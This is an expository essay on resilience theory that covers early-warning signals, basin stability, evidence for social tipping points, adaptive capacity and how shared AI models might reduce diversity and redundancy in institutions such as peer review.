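Some researchers reason similarly about whole societies. Bertolami and Nyström (2026), in *Setting up the physical principles of resilience*, write that growing inequality and changing social norms erode resilience, so that smaller disturbances can push a society into another state. They state this as background to a physical model of the Earth and do not test it. Whether societies have such thresholds is a separate question.

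### Slower recovery as a warning

A system recovers more slowly from shocks when it is near a threshold. This effect, called critical slowing down, might give us warning before a collapse. In the model without outside pressure, suppose reviewing becomes more burdensome and the threshold a rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while r stays at 1. The return rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the return time rises from 1.25 to 2.5 years. At a = 0.9, the return time is ten years.

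Detecting this doesn't require a crisis. Small disturbances constantly affect most systems, and if recovery is slow, the effects of one are still there when the next arrives. Successive measurements then become more alike (their autocorrelation rises), and the swings get larger (their variance rises). If the journal keeps having small random losses, the correlation between one year's shortage of reviewers and the next year's is about e^−0.8, or 0.45, at a return rate of 0.8. When the rate drops to 0.4, the correlation rises to 0.67 and the variance doubles.

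The warning disappears if r rises at the same time as a. Software that helps editors replace a missing reviewer within a day might speed up recovery from small losses while the growing load raises the threshold. If r goes from 1 to 3 while a goes from 0.2 to 0.6, the correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.30 and the variance falls by a third. The journal looks safer by both indicators, but the loss it can tolerate has halved. If r rises just enough, the return rate stays constant. With r = 8 and a = 0.9 the rate is still 0.8, but a loss of just over 10% is fatal.

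This can happen outside the journal model too. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes theoretical work on "critical speeding up", in which recovery gets faster as a transition approaches. It can happen when a gradual change narrows the basin rather than making it shallower. Raising r and a together has a similar effect.

Warnings based on slow recovery can also be false alarms. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that the same signals can come before smooth, reversible changes, so a manager cannot tell from a rising correlation whether a collapse or a mild adjustment is coming. Even when a collapse is coming, the signals can't be used to predict when it will happen or what will follow.

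They also describe three ways in which a system can collapse with no such warning:

- Random disturbances can happen to add up and carry the system over the threshold, although the threshold itself hasn't moved.
- Conditions can change faster than the system can follow, so that it falls behind its own moving basin.
- A single large shock, such as a severe drought, can push the system out directly.

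O'Brien and colleagues tested the signals on records of plankton, which are small drifting organisms, from nine lakes in several parts of the world. They first checked whether any abrupt change in each lake fitted the theory, looking for a sudden jump over time, a matching jump as temperature and nutrients changed, two separate clusters of typical values, and signs of hysteresis. Four cases passed, each in a different lake and involving either plant or animal plankton, but not both. The animal plankton in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, did not pass because they changed suddenly over time but showed no matching jump when plotted against conditions in the water.

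They then tested how well each method distinguished records that led up to a transition from records that did not. Although they prepared the data in the way that most favoured the methods on the records with a transition, most indicators did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better than those that used one at a time, and a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping points did poorly. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that ecologists should look for ways to predict a loss of resilience that don't depend on this theory of thresholds.

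It was a hard test, since half of the yearly records covered 17 years or fewer before the transition, but few institutions are likely to have better data. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* finds that missing and extreme values can also mislead these methods. A monthly count of a journal's active reviewers would probably have many of both.

How quickly a system recovers is therefore a weak guide to how large a shock it can take. Slowing recovery is a reason to look for a threshold, especially if someone can name the feedback that would create one. Steady or faster recovery gives almost no reassurance.

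### Measuring the whole basin

Morr and colleagues collect several ways to measure the basin itself when the system's equations are known. Basin stability is the probability that a system returns to its stable state after a disturbance chosen at random from a stated range. The minimal critical shock is the smallest disturbance in that range that can push the system out of the basin for good.

For the two journals without outside pressure, the minimal critical shock is a loss of 80% for the slow journal and 40% for the fast one, provided losses that large are possible. Basin stability depends more heavily on which losses the analyst expects. If every loss between nothing and 50% is equally likely, the slow journal has a basin stability of 100% and the fast journal 80%. If losses never exceed 30%, both score 100%. A high score therefore covers only the expected shocks and can be badly wrong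 if an unforeseen one occurs.

Basin stability and the minimal critical shock give similar information when a system has only one variable, but they can disagree when it has several, because a huge basin can still have an edge close by in one direction. A lake might survive the loss of nearly all its mussels but not a modest loss of stoneworts, so its basin stability could be high while its minimal critical shock was small. Measuring distances also requires a common scale, and there is no obvious way to compare a kilogram of bream with a milligram of phosphorus. Morr and colleagues suggest giving the variables different weights in such cases, but the analyst still has to choose the weights.

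A system may also recover too late. Morr and colleagues therefore include finite-time basin stability, which counts only the disturbances from which the system recovers within a set period. If a journal has to return to 90% of its original number of reviewers within five years, a loss of 39% counts as a failure for the fast journal, even though that loss lies inside the basin.

They used three models from climate science and ecology to see how the measures behave before a collapse. For each setting of a chosen condition, they simulated the system from 100,000 starting points and recorded where it ended up. The results for an ocean current differ sharply from those for a pair of species.

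The ocean model represents the circulation that carries warm, salty water from the tropics to the North Atlantic and is important for Europe's climate. Meltwater from Greenland may weaken it. The model reduces the Atlantic to three boxes of water and has two stable states, one with a strong current and one with a weak or reversed current. As Morr and colleagues added fresh water, the basin of the strong current shrank steadily, reaching zero just as that state disappeared. The return time grew without limit at the same point. Ecological and engineering resilience were therefore lost together, and measuring either would have given a warning.

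The typical time the model took to recover from disturbances of all sizes was still a misleading measure, because it rose as the collapse approached but plunged immediately before it. Morr and colleagues suggest that the starting points with the slowest recoveries had by then dropped out of the shrinking basin, leaving only those with quick recoveries. A study of how fast troubled institutions recover could be misleading in a similar way if it left out those that never recovered.

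The other model describes a predator and its prey. Without predators, the prey population x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(x − E), which has the same form as the journal equation with r = 1, so the prey die out if their population falls below E. The model has a state in which both species survive, one in which only the prey survive, and one in which both are extinct.

As E approached about 0.398, the return time of the state with both species grew without limit. Both species survived, and their numbers began to rise and fall in a stable, regular cycle. A conservationist who took the slowing recovery as a warning of extinction would have seen what looked like a false alarm.

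At about E = 0.423 the cycle disappeared, and every remaining stable state was missing at least one species. The cycle's basin was still substantial just before this, then vanished all at once because the cycle had expanded until it touched the basin's edge. Morr and colleagues conclude that basin stability is not a reliable indicator of an approaching collapse in this model. In the terms of Walker and colleagues, the system still had plenty of latitude but had become extremely precarious, because its ordinary swings took it up to the threshold.

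A researcher would therefore have to track the size of the basin, the distance to its nearest edge and how far the system normally fluctuates. Even with known equations, the computation grows quickly because the number of starting points needed rises exponentially with the number of variables. Journals, newspapers and parliaments have no agreed equations, and nobody can restart them 100,000 times to see what happens. Evidence about their thresholds has to come mostly from the few similar institutions that have collapsed or come close to it.

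## Whether societies have thresholds as some ecosystems do

An argument that AI shrinks society's basin of attraction assumes that the basin has an edge, with another lasting state beyond it. Thirty years of measurements make that assumption plausible for Lake Veluwe, but it needs separate evidence for a society, which could also get steadily worse without crossing a threshold.

### What would show a second stable state

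Take two towns with the same incomes, tax laws and number of inspectors. In one, nearly everybody pays their taxes, and in the other hardly anybody does. Three findings together would be good evidence that these are alternative stable states:

- Both patterns last for decades under the same conditions.
- A town's pattern depends on its history. If a bad year turned the honest town into a cheating one, the end of the bad year would not turn it back.
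- Reinforcing feedback maintains each pattern. Where few people cheat, inspectors can check every suspect and cheating doesn't pay. Where most people cheat, the same inspectors can't keep up, so it does.

A sudden change in a town wouldn't be enough. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and his co-authors use a small model of public opinion that helps to explain why. It comes from Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, and without its random term it is

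A(t) = tanh(P + c · A(t−1))

A is the average attitude, from −1 (everybody is content) to +1 (everybody wants change). P is how serious people think their problems are, with zero as neutral, and c is how strongly they follow their peers. The tanh function keeps A between −1 and +1.

With c = 0.9, an invented value, each level of P has only one settled attitude. If P rises from −0.1 to +0.1, the share of people who want change still rises from 25% to 75%. When P falls again, the share goes back down the same path, so this society has no threshold.

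With c = 1.5, a society can settle into either of two attitudes whenever P is between about −0.21 and +0.21. At P = 0.1, about 10% of people want change if the society was previously content, and about 95% if it was discontented. When P rises past 0.21 in a content society, the share who want change jumps from 21% to 96%, and it doesn't drop back until P falls below −0.21.

A historian who saw only the rise in discontent would see a rapid swing in both societies. To tell them apart, the historian would need to know what happened when the problems eased. A society with only one stable state can also change suddenly if its conditions do, as in a conquest.

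Rocha and colleagues point out that proving hysteresis would mean deliberately tipping a system and then restoring it, which is often impossible or unethical. They don't accept models as proof either, because a model contains only the processes its builder put in. For example, simple models of how behaviour spreads produce smooth change, while models that divide people into groups or networks can produce hysteresis.

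The Stockholm Resilience Centre keeps a database of more than 3,500 abrupt, lasting shifts in ecosystems and the societies that depend on them. But it includes only cases for which someone has proposed a clear feedback mechanism, so it can't show how common thresholds are. Rocha and colleagues say that researchers rarely document cases in which the expected shift failed to happen.

### Slower recovery in Pueblo villages

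The best-known evidence from a past society comes from timber that Pueblo farmers built with in what is now the south-western United States. The outermost ring of a beam can show the year the tree was felled. Scheffer and colleagues used these dates to count the trees felled each year between about AD 500 and 1300.

Building came in four long bursts with sharp lulls between them. Around the lulls, communities broke up, and people tried new places to live and new styles of architecture and pottery. Building also dropped sharply in 1217, partway through the last burst, so the researchers had five transformations to study.

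They tested whether building showed critical slowing down before each transformation. After removing the long-term trend, they measured how closely the number of trees felled in one year resembled the number in the year before, using a sliding window of 60 years (20 for the two shortest periods). This autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations, and the yearly swings also grew. By comparing the records with 1,000 randomised versions of each, they estimated a 0.38% probability that such a set of rises would occur by chance.

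Bad harvests alone don't seem to explain the first three transformations. The researchers used separate tree-ring data, which track temperature and rainfall, to estimate how much land was suitable for growing maize each year. Sharp dips occurred throughout the 800 years without ending a period, and building had already begun to decline before the drought of the mid-1100s. But the drop in 1217 coincided with unusually poor conditions for maize, so the climate may have played a larger part then. The researchers also thought it unlikely that people had simply become more inclined to repeat what they did the previous year, because that would probably not have made the swings larger.

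The final transformation was different. In the late 1200s, all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region during a severe climatic downturn. The indicators were erratic beforehand, perhaps because the record was short. The researchers attribute the departure to external causes, including the climate and pressure from other groups.

This study, then, measured slower recovery. The hysteresis is in its model of opinion. The researchers could not observe opinion, so they had to assume that discontent affected how many trees people cut. Periods of heavy building were on average no better for maize than the lulls, which hints at two states under the same conditions. But population, inequality and the resources near villages were also changing, so the conditions were not really the same. Every stretch of the record that the researchers tested also ended in a collapse of building, so we don't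 know how often the same signal appears when no collapse follows.

### States that became more fragile with age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues later looked for declining resilience in how long states lasted (*The vulnerability of aging states*, 2023). They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study the risk of death at each age. The sample was 324 premodern states across five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

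If states don't age, their risk of ending is the same every year. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, for example, a state has a 39% chance of ending within the next century whether it is new or 200 years old. An article on the website Resilience mentions an earlier study of 42 empires that found a constant risk. According to the article, the risk in a larger sample rose steeply for about two centuries after a state was founded and then levelled off, and a second database of 291 political units gave similar results.

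The levelling off may occur because some states were always more fragile than others and tended to end first, leaving a sturdier group, rather than because old states grow tougher. This effect makes the early rise more convincing, because losing the weakest states should lower the average risk. The rise could still be partly an artefact if historical records tend to leave out states that lasted only a few years, which would make young states look safer than they were.

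The study therefore supports the idea that states become more fragile as they age. This could come from a shrinking basin, and *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) reproduces the researchers' drawing of an ageing society that becomes easier to push into another stable state, but the drawing is a conceptual model. A rising risk could also mean that older states attracted stronger enemies. And the end of a state isn't necessarily a shift to another stable state, because a conqueror may run the place much as the old rulers did. The researchers say only that the pattern is a reason to look for mechanisms, and they suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at the expense of others.

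In a statement from the University of Exeter, Scheffer said that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised past ones. That may be right, but the data come only from premodern states.

### A tipping point in the laboratory

The clearest evidence of a social tipping point comes from a naming game. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of players looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

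A committed minority in each group, working with the researchers, then always used the same new name. In five groups the minority was smaller than 25%, and it always failed. On average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end, and those who had switched during the game tended to switch back. In the other five groups the minority was between 25% and 31%, and in each of them most of the other players adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by one person, and only the larger one succeeded.

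These groups come close to meeting all three conditions. Either name would have worked equally well, so two conventions were possible under the same rules. Which one a group used depended on what its members had done earlier. The reward for matching created reinforcing feedback by giving each player a reason to follow the rest.

A model by Centola and colleagues explains why the minority had to be about a quarter. Each ordinary player uses whichever name came up most often in the last 12 names heard. Let C be the committed share of the group, x the share of all names used that are the new one, and f(x) the chance that the new name made up most of a player's last 12. If ties count half, the group is in balance when

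x = C + (1 − C) · f(x)

When x is 0.32, f(x) is about 0.103, so C is (0.32 − 0.103)/(1 − 0.103), or 0.242. This is the largest committed share at which the old name can remain dominant. If the minority is any larger, the new name spreads until everybody uses it. The simulations by Centola and colleagues gave the same figure, 24.2%, for large groups.

In Rocha and colleagues' terms, a committed minority of 24.2% is a tipping point, while the threshold is the share of ordinary players who have to switch before the rest follow. According to the equation, the threshold is 50% with no committed minority and about 23% when the minority is 21% of the group. At the tipping point, the threshold has fallen to about 10%, where it meets the stable state. A larger minority therefore shrinks the basin, much as pressure did in the model of the slow journal, but this model predicted about 80% of the choices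 that real people made.

Centola and colleagues kept the minority using the new name until the game ended, so the experiment doesn't show that the new convention would have lasted on its own. They also warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their simulations, a minority of less than 10% could succeed if people liked the new name twice as much as the old one.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers built the feedback into the game. They paid people to match, and the players couldn't leave the group or change the rules. The result should apply best where people gain mainly by doing what others do, as with languages, technical standards and some social norms. It is weaker evidence about outcomes such as national income or public health, which depend on many other things. Even for norms, *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes predicting when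 a society will reach a tipping threshold as a major challenge, because there has been little experimental data.

### Science as a possible case

In *Below the Surface* (2026), the physicist Pawel Sobkowicz tries to apply these ideas to a single institution, asking whether science as a social activity could collapse under slow pressures although it looks healthy by the usual measures. The number of publications has grown by about 4% a year over the modern era. Yet when a large project repeated published psychology experiments, only 36 of 97 results held up. By one measure, the average paper became about 90% less likely to push its field in a new direction between 1945 and 2010, although other researchers dispute the measure.

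Sobkowicz argues that healthy output figures can hide damage because the system rewards those figures. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing will publish more, whether or not they discover more. He also claims that nearly all funded projects report success, since the researcher, the university and the funder all benefit from saying so. His evidence for this is mostly his own dealings with funding agencies, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

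He describes seven ways in which science could fail:

- It makes fewer important discoveries.
- Talented people leave or never join.
- False findings build up in the literature.
- Funding shrinks or becomes concentrated in a few places.
- The public withdraws its trust, or politicians restrict researchers' freedom.
- Peer review, replication and correction stop working.
- Badly tested or misused research harms people.

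These failures could reinforce one another. If the public loses trust in science, for example, governments may cut funding. With less money, institutions do fewer replication studies, so more errors survive, and trust falls further when they come to light. Such feedback could maintain a degraded state. But Sobkowicz offers the links as hypotheses and hasn't measured how strong any of them are. A chain of small effects could easily die out, in which case trust in science would settle at a slightly lower level.

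To describe how such damage might build up, he borrows from two fields. Engineers who study metal under a constant load use an equation in which existing damage speeds up further damage:

dω/dt = C · (σ / (1 − ω))^ν

Here ω is the share of the material that has failed, σ is the load, and C and ν depend on the material. As parts of a beam fail, the intact parts carry more of the load. With ν = 3, the beam is only 16% damaged halfway through its life and 44% damaged after nine tenths of it, and the rest fails in the last tenth. A manager who checked only whether the bridge was open would not notice the damage until the beam failed.

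The beam fails suddenly even though it has no second basin. It has no tendency to recover, so removing the load stops the damage without undoing it. If science resembles the beam, it has no basin for AI or anything else to shrink, and the useful question is how fast damage is accumulating. Sobkowicz adds the ecologists' model because a degraded institution, unlike the beam, might recover, though hysteresis could make recovery long and difficult. He keeps the engineers' model partly because it can represent opponents who deliberately attack the weakest part, such as campaigners who spread doubt about vaccines.

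The two models require different evidence, and there isn't yet enough for either. Sobkowicz proposes tracking discovery, verification, public trust and the supply of researchers, but he hasn't written the equations that would link them, and the early-warning signals he wants don't exist yet. On whether science is merely strained or close to a tipping point, he writes, "We cannot answer this question here and now."

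Sobkowicz discusses AI only briefly in the paper. He suggests that people who can get a fluent answer from a chatbot may see less need for experts, and notes that the size and even the direction of the effect on trust are still disputed.

### Do the ecologists' terms fit societies?

Some social scientists see a more basic problem than missing data. In *Why Resilience Is Unappealing to Social Science*, Lennart Olsson and colleagues (2015) argued that the ecological concepts of system boundaries, equilibria and functions do not apply to societies, where people have conflicting interests and can act deliberately to change their situation.

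In the Pueblo case, whether the society collapsed depends on where we draw its boundary. Farming society in the Four Corners region collapsed completely in the late 1200s, but if we draw the boundary around the people, many of them moved south and carried on farming, though they gave up many old practices. Neither choice is obviously wrong. Rocha and colleagues accept that boundaries are subjective and that hysteresis can depend on them, but show that this happens in nature too. Some climate scientists doubt that Arctic summer sea ice has a tipping point, since the ice could return if the climate cooled. But if the system includes the species and cultures that depend on the ice, the loss is irreversible. So the objection doesn't rule out social thresholds, but anyone who claims to have found one has to say where the boundary is.

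Another difficulty is the idea of equilibrium, because societies keep changing and never settle at a fixed point. Rocha and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't require one. A basin can also contain a regular cycle or even chaotic movement, as Holling's budworm forest suggests. This answers the objection in principle but makes the theory harder to test. The four bursts of Pueblo building might be a series of different states or one long cycle that never left its basin, and 800 years of data aren't enough to tell which.

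"Function" is harder to defend. Ecologists can usually agree on what a lake does when it is clear, but people disagree about what an institution is for, and a state that suits one group may harm another. Sobkowicz similarly thinks "collapse" has no universal meaning in science, because people who value curiosity, new technology or protection from dangerous research would each call a different failure a collapse. Researchers can name the function they have in mind, as Carpenter and colleagues recommended, but no measurement can show whether it is the right one.

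Deliberate action could undermine the comparison between societies and ecosystems. People, unlike stoneworts, can learn that they are near a threshold and organise to move it. They can also exploit a threshold, or use their power to keep an unpopular system in place. Rocha and colleagues concede that studies of abrupt shifts have given little attention to agency, and recommend borrowing from research on deliberate social transformation, where agency and power are central.

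The naming experiment shows that deliberate action and tipping points can exist together, since a group of people tipped the convention by trying to change it. But those players could not change the rules. Outside the laboratory, an editor who notices that reviewers are quitting can start to pay them, and a government can hire more tax inspectors. These changes would alter the feedback the threshold depends on. A threshold estimated from past behaviour may therefore move once people learn about it, and how far it moves depends on whether those who see the danger can change the rules.

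## Resilience as the capacity to adapt or to become something else

If an editor starts paying reviewers because too many are quitting, the journal's threshold moves, and the journal may survive a loss that would have ruined it a year earlier. Return time and basin size describe the journal as it stands, but not the editor's ability to change it. That ability is adaptive capacity, which Walker and colleagues call adaptability and define as "the capacity of actors in a system to influence resilience".

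Walker and colleagues attribute adaptability to people because a system as a whole has no intentions. Market prices, for example, emerge from what many buyers and sellers want, although nobody sets out to produce them. People also change resilience by accident, as farmers do when fertiliser from their fields ends up in a lake. In their account, a system's adaptability depends on whether people can deliberately act together to keep it out of a basin they don't want or return it to one they do.

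Carl Folke and colleagues (2010) adopt this definition in a synthesis included in the collection *Community Resilience to Climate Change*. They add that adaptive capacity keeps certain processes going as internal demands and external forces change, whereas transformability is the ability to replace the system altogether.

### What people can do to a basin

The model of reviewers helps to show what managing resilience involves. In that model, x is the share of careful reviewers, a is the threshold, and r is how quickly people react to one another. Walker and colleagues list four things that people can do, and each has a counterpart at a journal:

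- Move the threshold. Editors could shorten the review form, so that fewer reviewers are enough to keep the work bearable and a falls.
- Move the system away from the threshold. They could recruit more reviewers, which raises x.
- Make the threshold harder to reach. They could sign reviewers up for two-year terms, so that a bad season drives fewer of them out.
- Act on larger or smaller systems. They could persuade universities to count reviewing towards promotion.

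All four can also be done badly or in the wrong direction. A publisher that doubles the length of the review form raises the threshold, whether or not it means to.

The effects of some of these actions last longer than others. Managers of a murky lake can add a chemical that locks up the phosphate, which moves the lake into its clear basin without changing the size of either basin. If farmers instead let the phosphorus in their soil run down, the murky basin shrinks and the clear one expands. Walker and colleagues count both as adaptability, but farmers who go on spreading fertiliser would presumably undo the chemical's effect.

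### Leaving the basin for good

Sometimes the basin people are stuck in has become too wide and deep for either kind of action to be realistic. In south-eastern Zimbabwe, decades of cattle ranching had made the vegetation worse for cattle, and ranchers' terms of trade had worsened. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many separate ranches became a few wildlife conservancies. The owners removed the livestock and fences and managed the land collectively for tourism and hunting.

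An equation for grass, shrubs and cattle can't represent this change, because the new system has no cattle and depends on the number of paying visitors, which was not in the equation. Walker and colleagues therefore describe transformation as creating a new set of basins with new variables. In the model of reviewers, the equivalent would be to stop asking reviewers for a verdict before publication and to rely on something else, such as readers' public criticism afterwards. The share x would then matter little, however low it fell.

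Walker and colleagues also cite Zimbabwe, where an autocratic national government later reversed some of these new arrangements. A local group can therefore have the ability to transform and still depend on whoever has power over it.

One way to prepare for a transformation is to describe several possible futures. In the Northern Highlands of Wisconsin, local people and scientists imagined four. In one, the region became a tourist theme park. In another, terrorism in Chicago drove people north and the government took more control of land and water. Walker and colleagues report that local media covered the scenarios widely and that the scenarios started a spirited debate. They think the exercise made a confusing set of simultaneous changes easier to discuss, which is a more modest result than making the region better at changing.

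Keeping a system as it is and being ready to replace it can also compete for the same money and attention. Walker and colleagues note a tension between the two, and give examples of people locked into one approach until it was too late, such as dams and flood control, or fighting forest fires on an ever larger scale.

### Threats that nobody has listed

A dam prepares a town for floods. Researchers call resilience to a named threat specified resilience, and describing it means answering Carpenter's question, "resilience of what to what?" General resilience is the ability to cope with threats of any kind, including unforeseen ones. A town that had spent its whole budget on a dam could be very good at surviving floods and have little general resilience.

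Since nobody can test a system against an unforeseen threat, researchers look for features that ought to help with most of them:

- Redundancy means that more than one part can do a job. If one of a hospital's two generators breaks down, the other can take over.
- Diversity of responses means that the parts that do the same job react differently to the same trouble. Two diesel generators will both stop in a fuel shortage, whereas a diesel generator and a set of solar panels probably won't.
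- Memory lets people rebuild after a disruption. Cumming, Barnes and colleagues (2005), in *An Exploratory Framework for the Empirical Measurement of Resilience*, give elderly people, customs, laws and archives as examples in societies, and seed banks in forests.
- Learning produces new responses when the old ones fail. Cumming and colleagues connect it with education, migration and the way people take up new technology.
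- Trust makes it easier to change rules quickly, because people will accept a cost now if they believe that others will do their share.

The evidence for this list is weaker than its popularity suggests. Walker and colleagues write "we speculate" before naming diversity of skills and occupations, trust, and strong and varied institutions. They find some support in the economist Joseph Stiglitz's comparison of good and bad outcomes after the fall of communism in Russia and the economic crisis in Southeast Asia, where the order in which countries built institutions and changed economic rules mattered. But this comparison covers only a few cases, interpreted after the event.

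Cumming and colleagues show that the features can also conflict. They studied forest regions of Latin America where governments were building roads and bridges. Roads carry information, money and goods, which should help people to learn, but they can also suppress diversity and local initiative. They therefore predicted that resilience would be highest with moderate connection to the outside world. A rival hypothesis was that every additional road makes local systems less resilient. They had not yet tested either hypothesis. They also warn that innovation can destabilise a society.

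### Four societies with the same resilience today

Adaptive capacity matters most under continuing pressure, because people then have to keep repairing what the pressure wears away. So far the threshold a in the model of reviewers has changed only when an analyst changed it. Now let it move on its own:

da/dt = p − m

Here p is the pressure from AI, and m is repair, or how much people lower the threshold each year. Machine-written submissions might raise the threshold by adding to everybody's workload, so that more reviewers are needed to keep the work bearable. Suppose a starts at 0.2 and p is 0.05 a year. As before, the numbers are invented.

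Four societies differ only in how much they repair:

| Repair per year | Tolerated loss today | After 2 years | After 8 years | After 10 years | Threshold reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 40% | 30% | Year 6 |
| 0.03 | 80% | 76% | 64% | 60% | Year 15 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Never |
| 0.05 at first, falling by 0.005 each year | 80% | 79% | 64% | 55% | Year 11 |

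Today all four tolerate the same loss, and if r is the same, they also have the same return time. A researcher who measured engineering and ecological resilience perfectly would then find no difference among the four.

The last society's early performance is the most misleading. For its first eight years it can tolerate a larger loss than the society that repairs at a constant 0.03, and after two years it is only one percentage point behind the society that never declines. But its repair keeps weakening and stops in year 10, when the threshold is 45%. A year later the threshold is 50%. This could happen if the editors who know how to redesign the rules retire and their successors, who have always let software handle the routine work, never learn enough to replace them.

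Steady resilience doesn't prove that a society can repair anything either. The third society's threshold stays at 20% because repair exactly matches pressure, but the threshold would also stay steady in a society with no pressure and no ability to repair. If the pressure on both rose by 0.05 a year, both would start to decline at the same speed, because the third society is already repairing as much as it can and the other can't repair at all.

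Delay also reduces the loss a society can tolerate. If a society can repair at 0.05 a year but takes four years to notice the problem, its threshold will have risen to 40% by the time repair starts. The threshold then holds steady, but the society can tolerate a loss of only 60%, and getting back to 80% would require repair faster than the pressure.

The tolerated loss in the table is also slightly too high, because it assumes that the threshold stays fixed while reviewers return. Suppose a shock removes half the reviewers in the first society in year 3, when the threshold is at 35%. With r = 1, the share of reviewers climbs to about 62%, but a little more than five years after the shock, the rising threshold overtakes it and the institution collapses. If the reviewers also do the repairing, a shock reduces repair too. Losing 40% of them would cut it from 0.05 to 0.03 until they came back,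 and the threshold would rise in the meantime.

The main weakness of this model is that the analyst chooses the repair rate. Rocha and colleagues point out that the mathematics of basins and tipping points does not define adaptation and transformation well. They describe building a model whose agents do things the programmer did not put there as an open problem. The calculation therefore shows why adaptive capacity matters, but it can't predict how much a real institution has.

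### Does AI remove diversity and redundancy?

AI could weaken adaptive capacity even if every system it runs works well. On this argument, AI makes organisations more alike and helps them cut whatever does not serve their immediate target, including the diversity and spare parts they would need in an unfamiliar crisis.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make several parts of this argument in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science society. They argue that when a few companies provide the models and platforms for many sectors, those sectors become vulnerable to the same failure at the same time, which reduces overall resilience. They also argue that developers often design AI systems to pursue only one objective. Their example is a supply-chain system that minimises cost and so picks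 shipping routes that emit more carbon than rail.

Shared models can do damage that nobody notices. Suppose three people review each paper, and each misses a serious flaw 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they all rely on the same language model, which also misses 20% of flaws, they miss the same ones, and the chance that a flaw gets past all three rises to 20%. If each reviewer has an even chance of relying on the model, that chance is 4.4%, more than five times the original rate. In every case each reviewer still misses 20% of flaws, so an editor who checked reviewers one at a time would see no change.

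Redundancy can disappear soon afterwards. If three reviewers always agree because they all use the same model, the second and third reviews look like a waste of money. An editor judged on speed and cost would have good reason to drop them, and the journal would then be short of reviewers if the model became unreliable.

The assessment offers limited evidence that this is happening. Schön and colleagues searched the academic literature and reports from outside academia between June and August 2025, and the first author chose which sources to include. They also interviewed six experts, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. They say their search did not follow a systematic protocol and the interviews are meant as illustrations, not as evidence of how common anything is. They base the claim about simultaneous failures on an earlier paper by Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022),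 not on any recorded failure.

The interviews contain evidence for both sides. An expert on food systems said that models might not work as well for small-scale farmers in the Global South who grow indigenous or little-used crops. If those farmers followed the models' advice anyway, they might switch to the few crops the models handle well, making their fields less diverse. But an expert on waste-sorting robots said that his company had tried to build one model for all kinds of waste and had changed course, partly because the work was so costly. The other waste expert had found that a model trained at one plant failed at another nearby. In that industry, local differences have so far worked against a single model.

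The same industry also gives reason to doubt that optimisation is to blame. One of the experts said that some customers want to process as much waste as possible, but only within limits on how much recyclable material the robots recover and how pure it is. A manager could set a similar limit for spare capacity, such as a minimum number of independent reviewers. Managers may be reluctant because spare capacity costs money every day and is useful only in rare emergencies, but that was true before AI. AI adds to the problem to the extent that it makes cutting spare capacity cheaper and faster.

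AI can also add diversity. If the language model joins the three reviewers as a fourth reader and its mistakes are independent of theirs, all four miss a flaw in only 0.16% of cases. AI can therefore strengthen or weaken the process, depending on whether it adds another judgement or replaces people's separate ones.

The assessment's worry about transformability may be better supported. Schön and colleagues describe how expensive infrastructure, training programmes and industry standards make it hard to change direction once a technology is established. One of their interviewees on oil and gas fears that AI will allow companies "to remain competitive for longer", as fracking did by opening up new reserves. In that case AI would make the oil industry more resilient, in the sense of being able to absorb larger shocks, and harder for society to replace.

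### What would count as failure?

Rocha and colleagues describe resilience as the capacity to cope with change, adapt to it or transform in response. A society copes if it stays the same, adapts if it changes its rules, and transforms if it turns into something else. An oil industry that survives by using AI counts as resilient, and on some definitions a society that gave up oil would too. Unless somebody specifies what would count as failure, almost any society that still has people in it could be called resilient.

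Walker and colleagues try to prevent this by distinguishing transformability from resilience, which requires a system to keep "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks". But they admit that the line between a closely related system and a fundamentally altered one can be fuzzy.

Cumming and colleagues propose a test to draw that line. Building on a separate 2005 paper by Cumming and Collier, they define resilience as a system's ability to keep its identity, which consists of its main components, the relationships between them, and the continuity of both over time. Researchers list the features that matter, decide in advance how much of each the system could lose and still be the same system, and then estimate how likely it is to lose more than that under stated conditions.

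In a ranching district, the essential features might be ranchers, livestock and the fact that the ranchers live off the animals. If the ranchers replaced sheep with goats, as some did in New South Wales, the district would adapt and keep its identity. By the same test, the Zimbabwean ranches lost their identity when the owners removed the cattle. This means only that they became a different system, which may well have suited the owners better.

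For a forest region of the Amazon, Cumming and colleagues suggest limits that can be checked, including the loss of more than a quarter of the forest, a fall of more than 30% in rural incomes from forest products, and a net loss of 10% of the population of protected reserves within five years because people move away.

These limits differ from thresholds that mark the edge of a basin. A region can fail the test by gradually losing a quarter of its forest, with no sudden shift or reinforcing feedback. A system can also move to a new basin without losing the features on the list. The test is useful for societies because researchers can apply it without first proving that a second stable state exists. It also prevents people from lowering their standards a little each year and concluding that nothing has changed.

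The choice of limits still depends on values, as Cumming and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend that the people who live in a system choose its essential features in workshops. For peer review, one essential feature might be that a human expert judges each paper. If Pangram Labs' figure of 21% machine-written reviews at ICLR 2026 is right, the conference would fail a test that allowed 20% and pass one that allowed 50%. Authors, publishers and readers might each choose a different limit, and the test can't show which of them is right. Cumming and colleagues had not yet tested the framework rigorously when they published it.

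### Whether the word should stay vague

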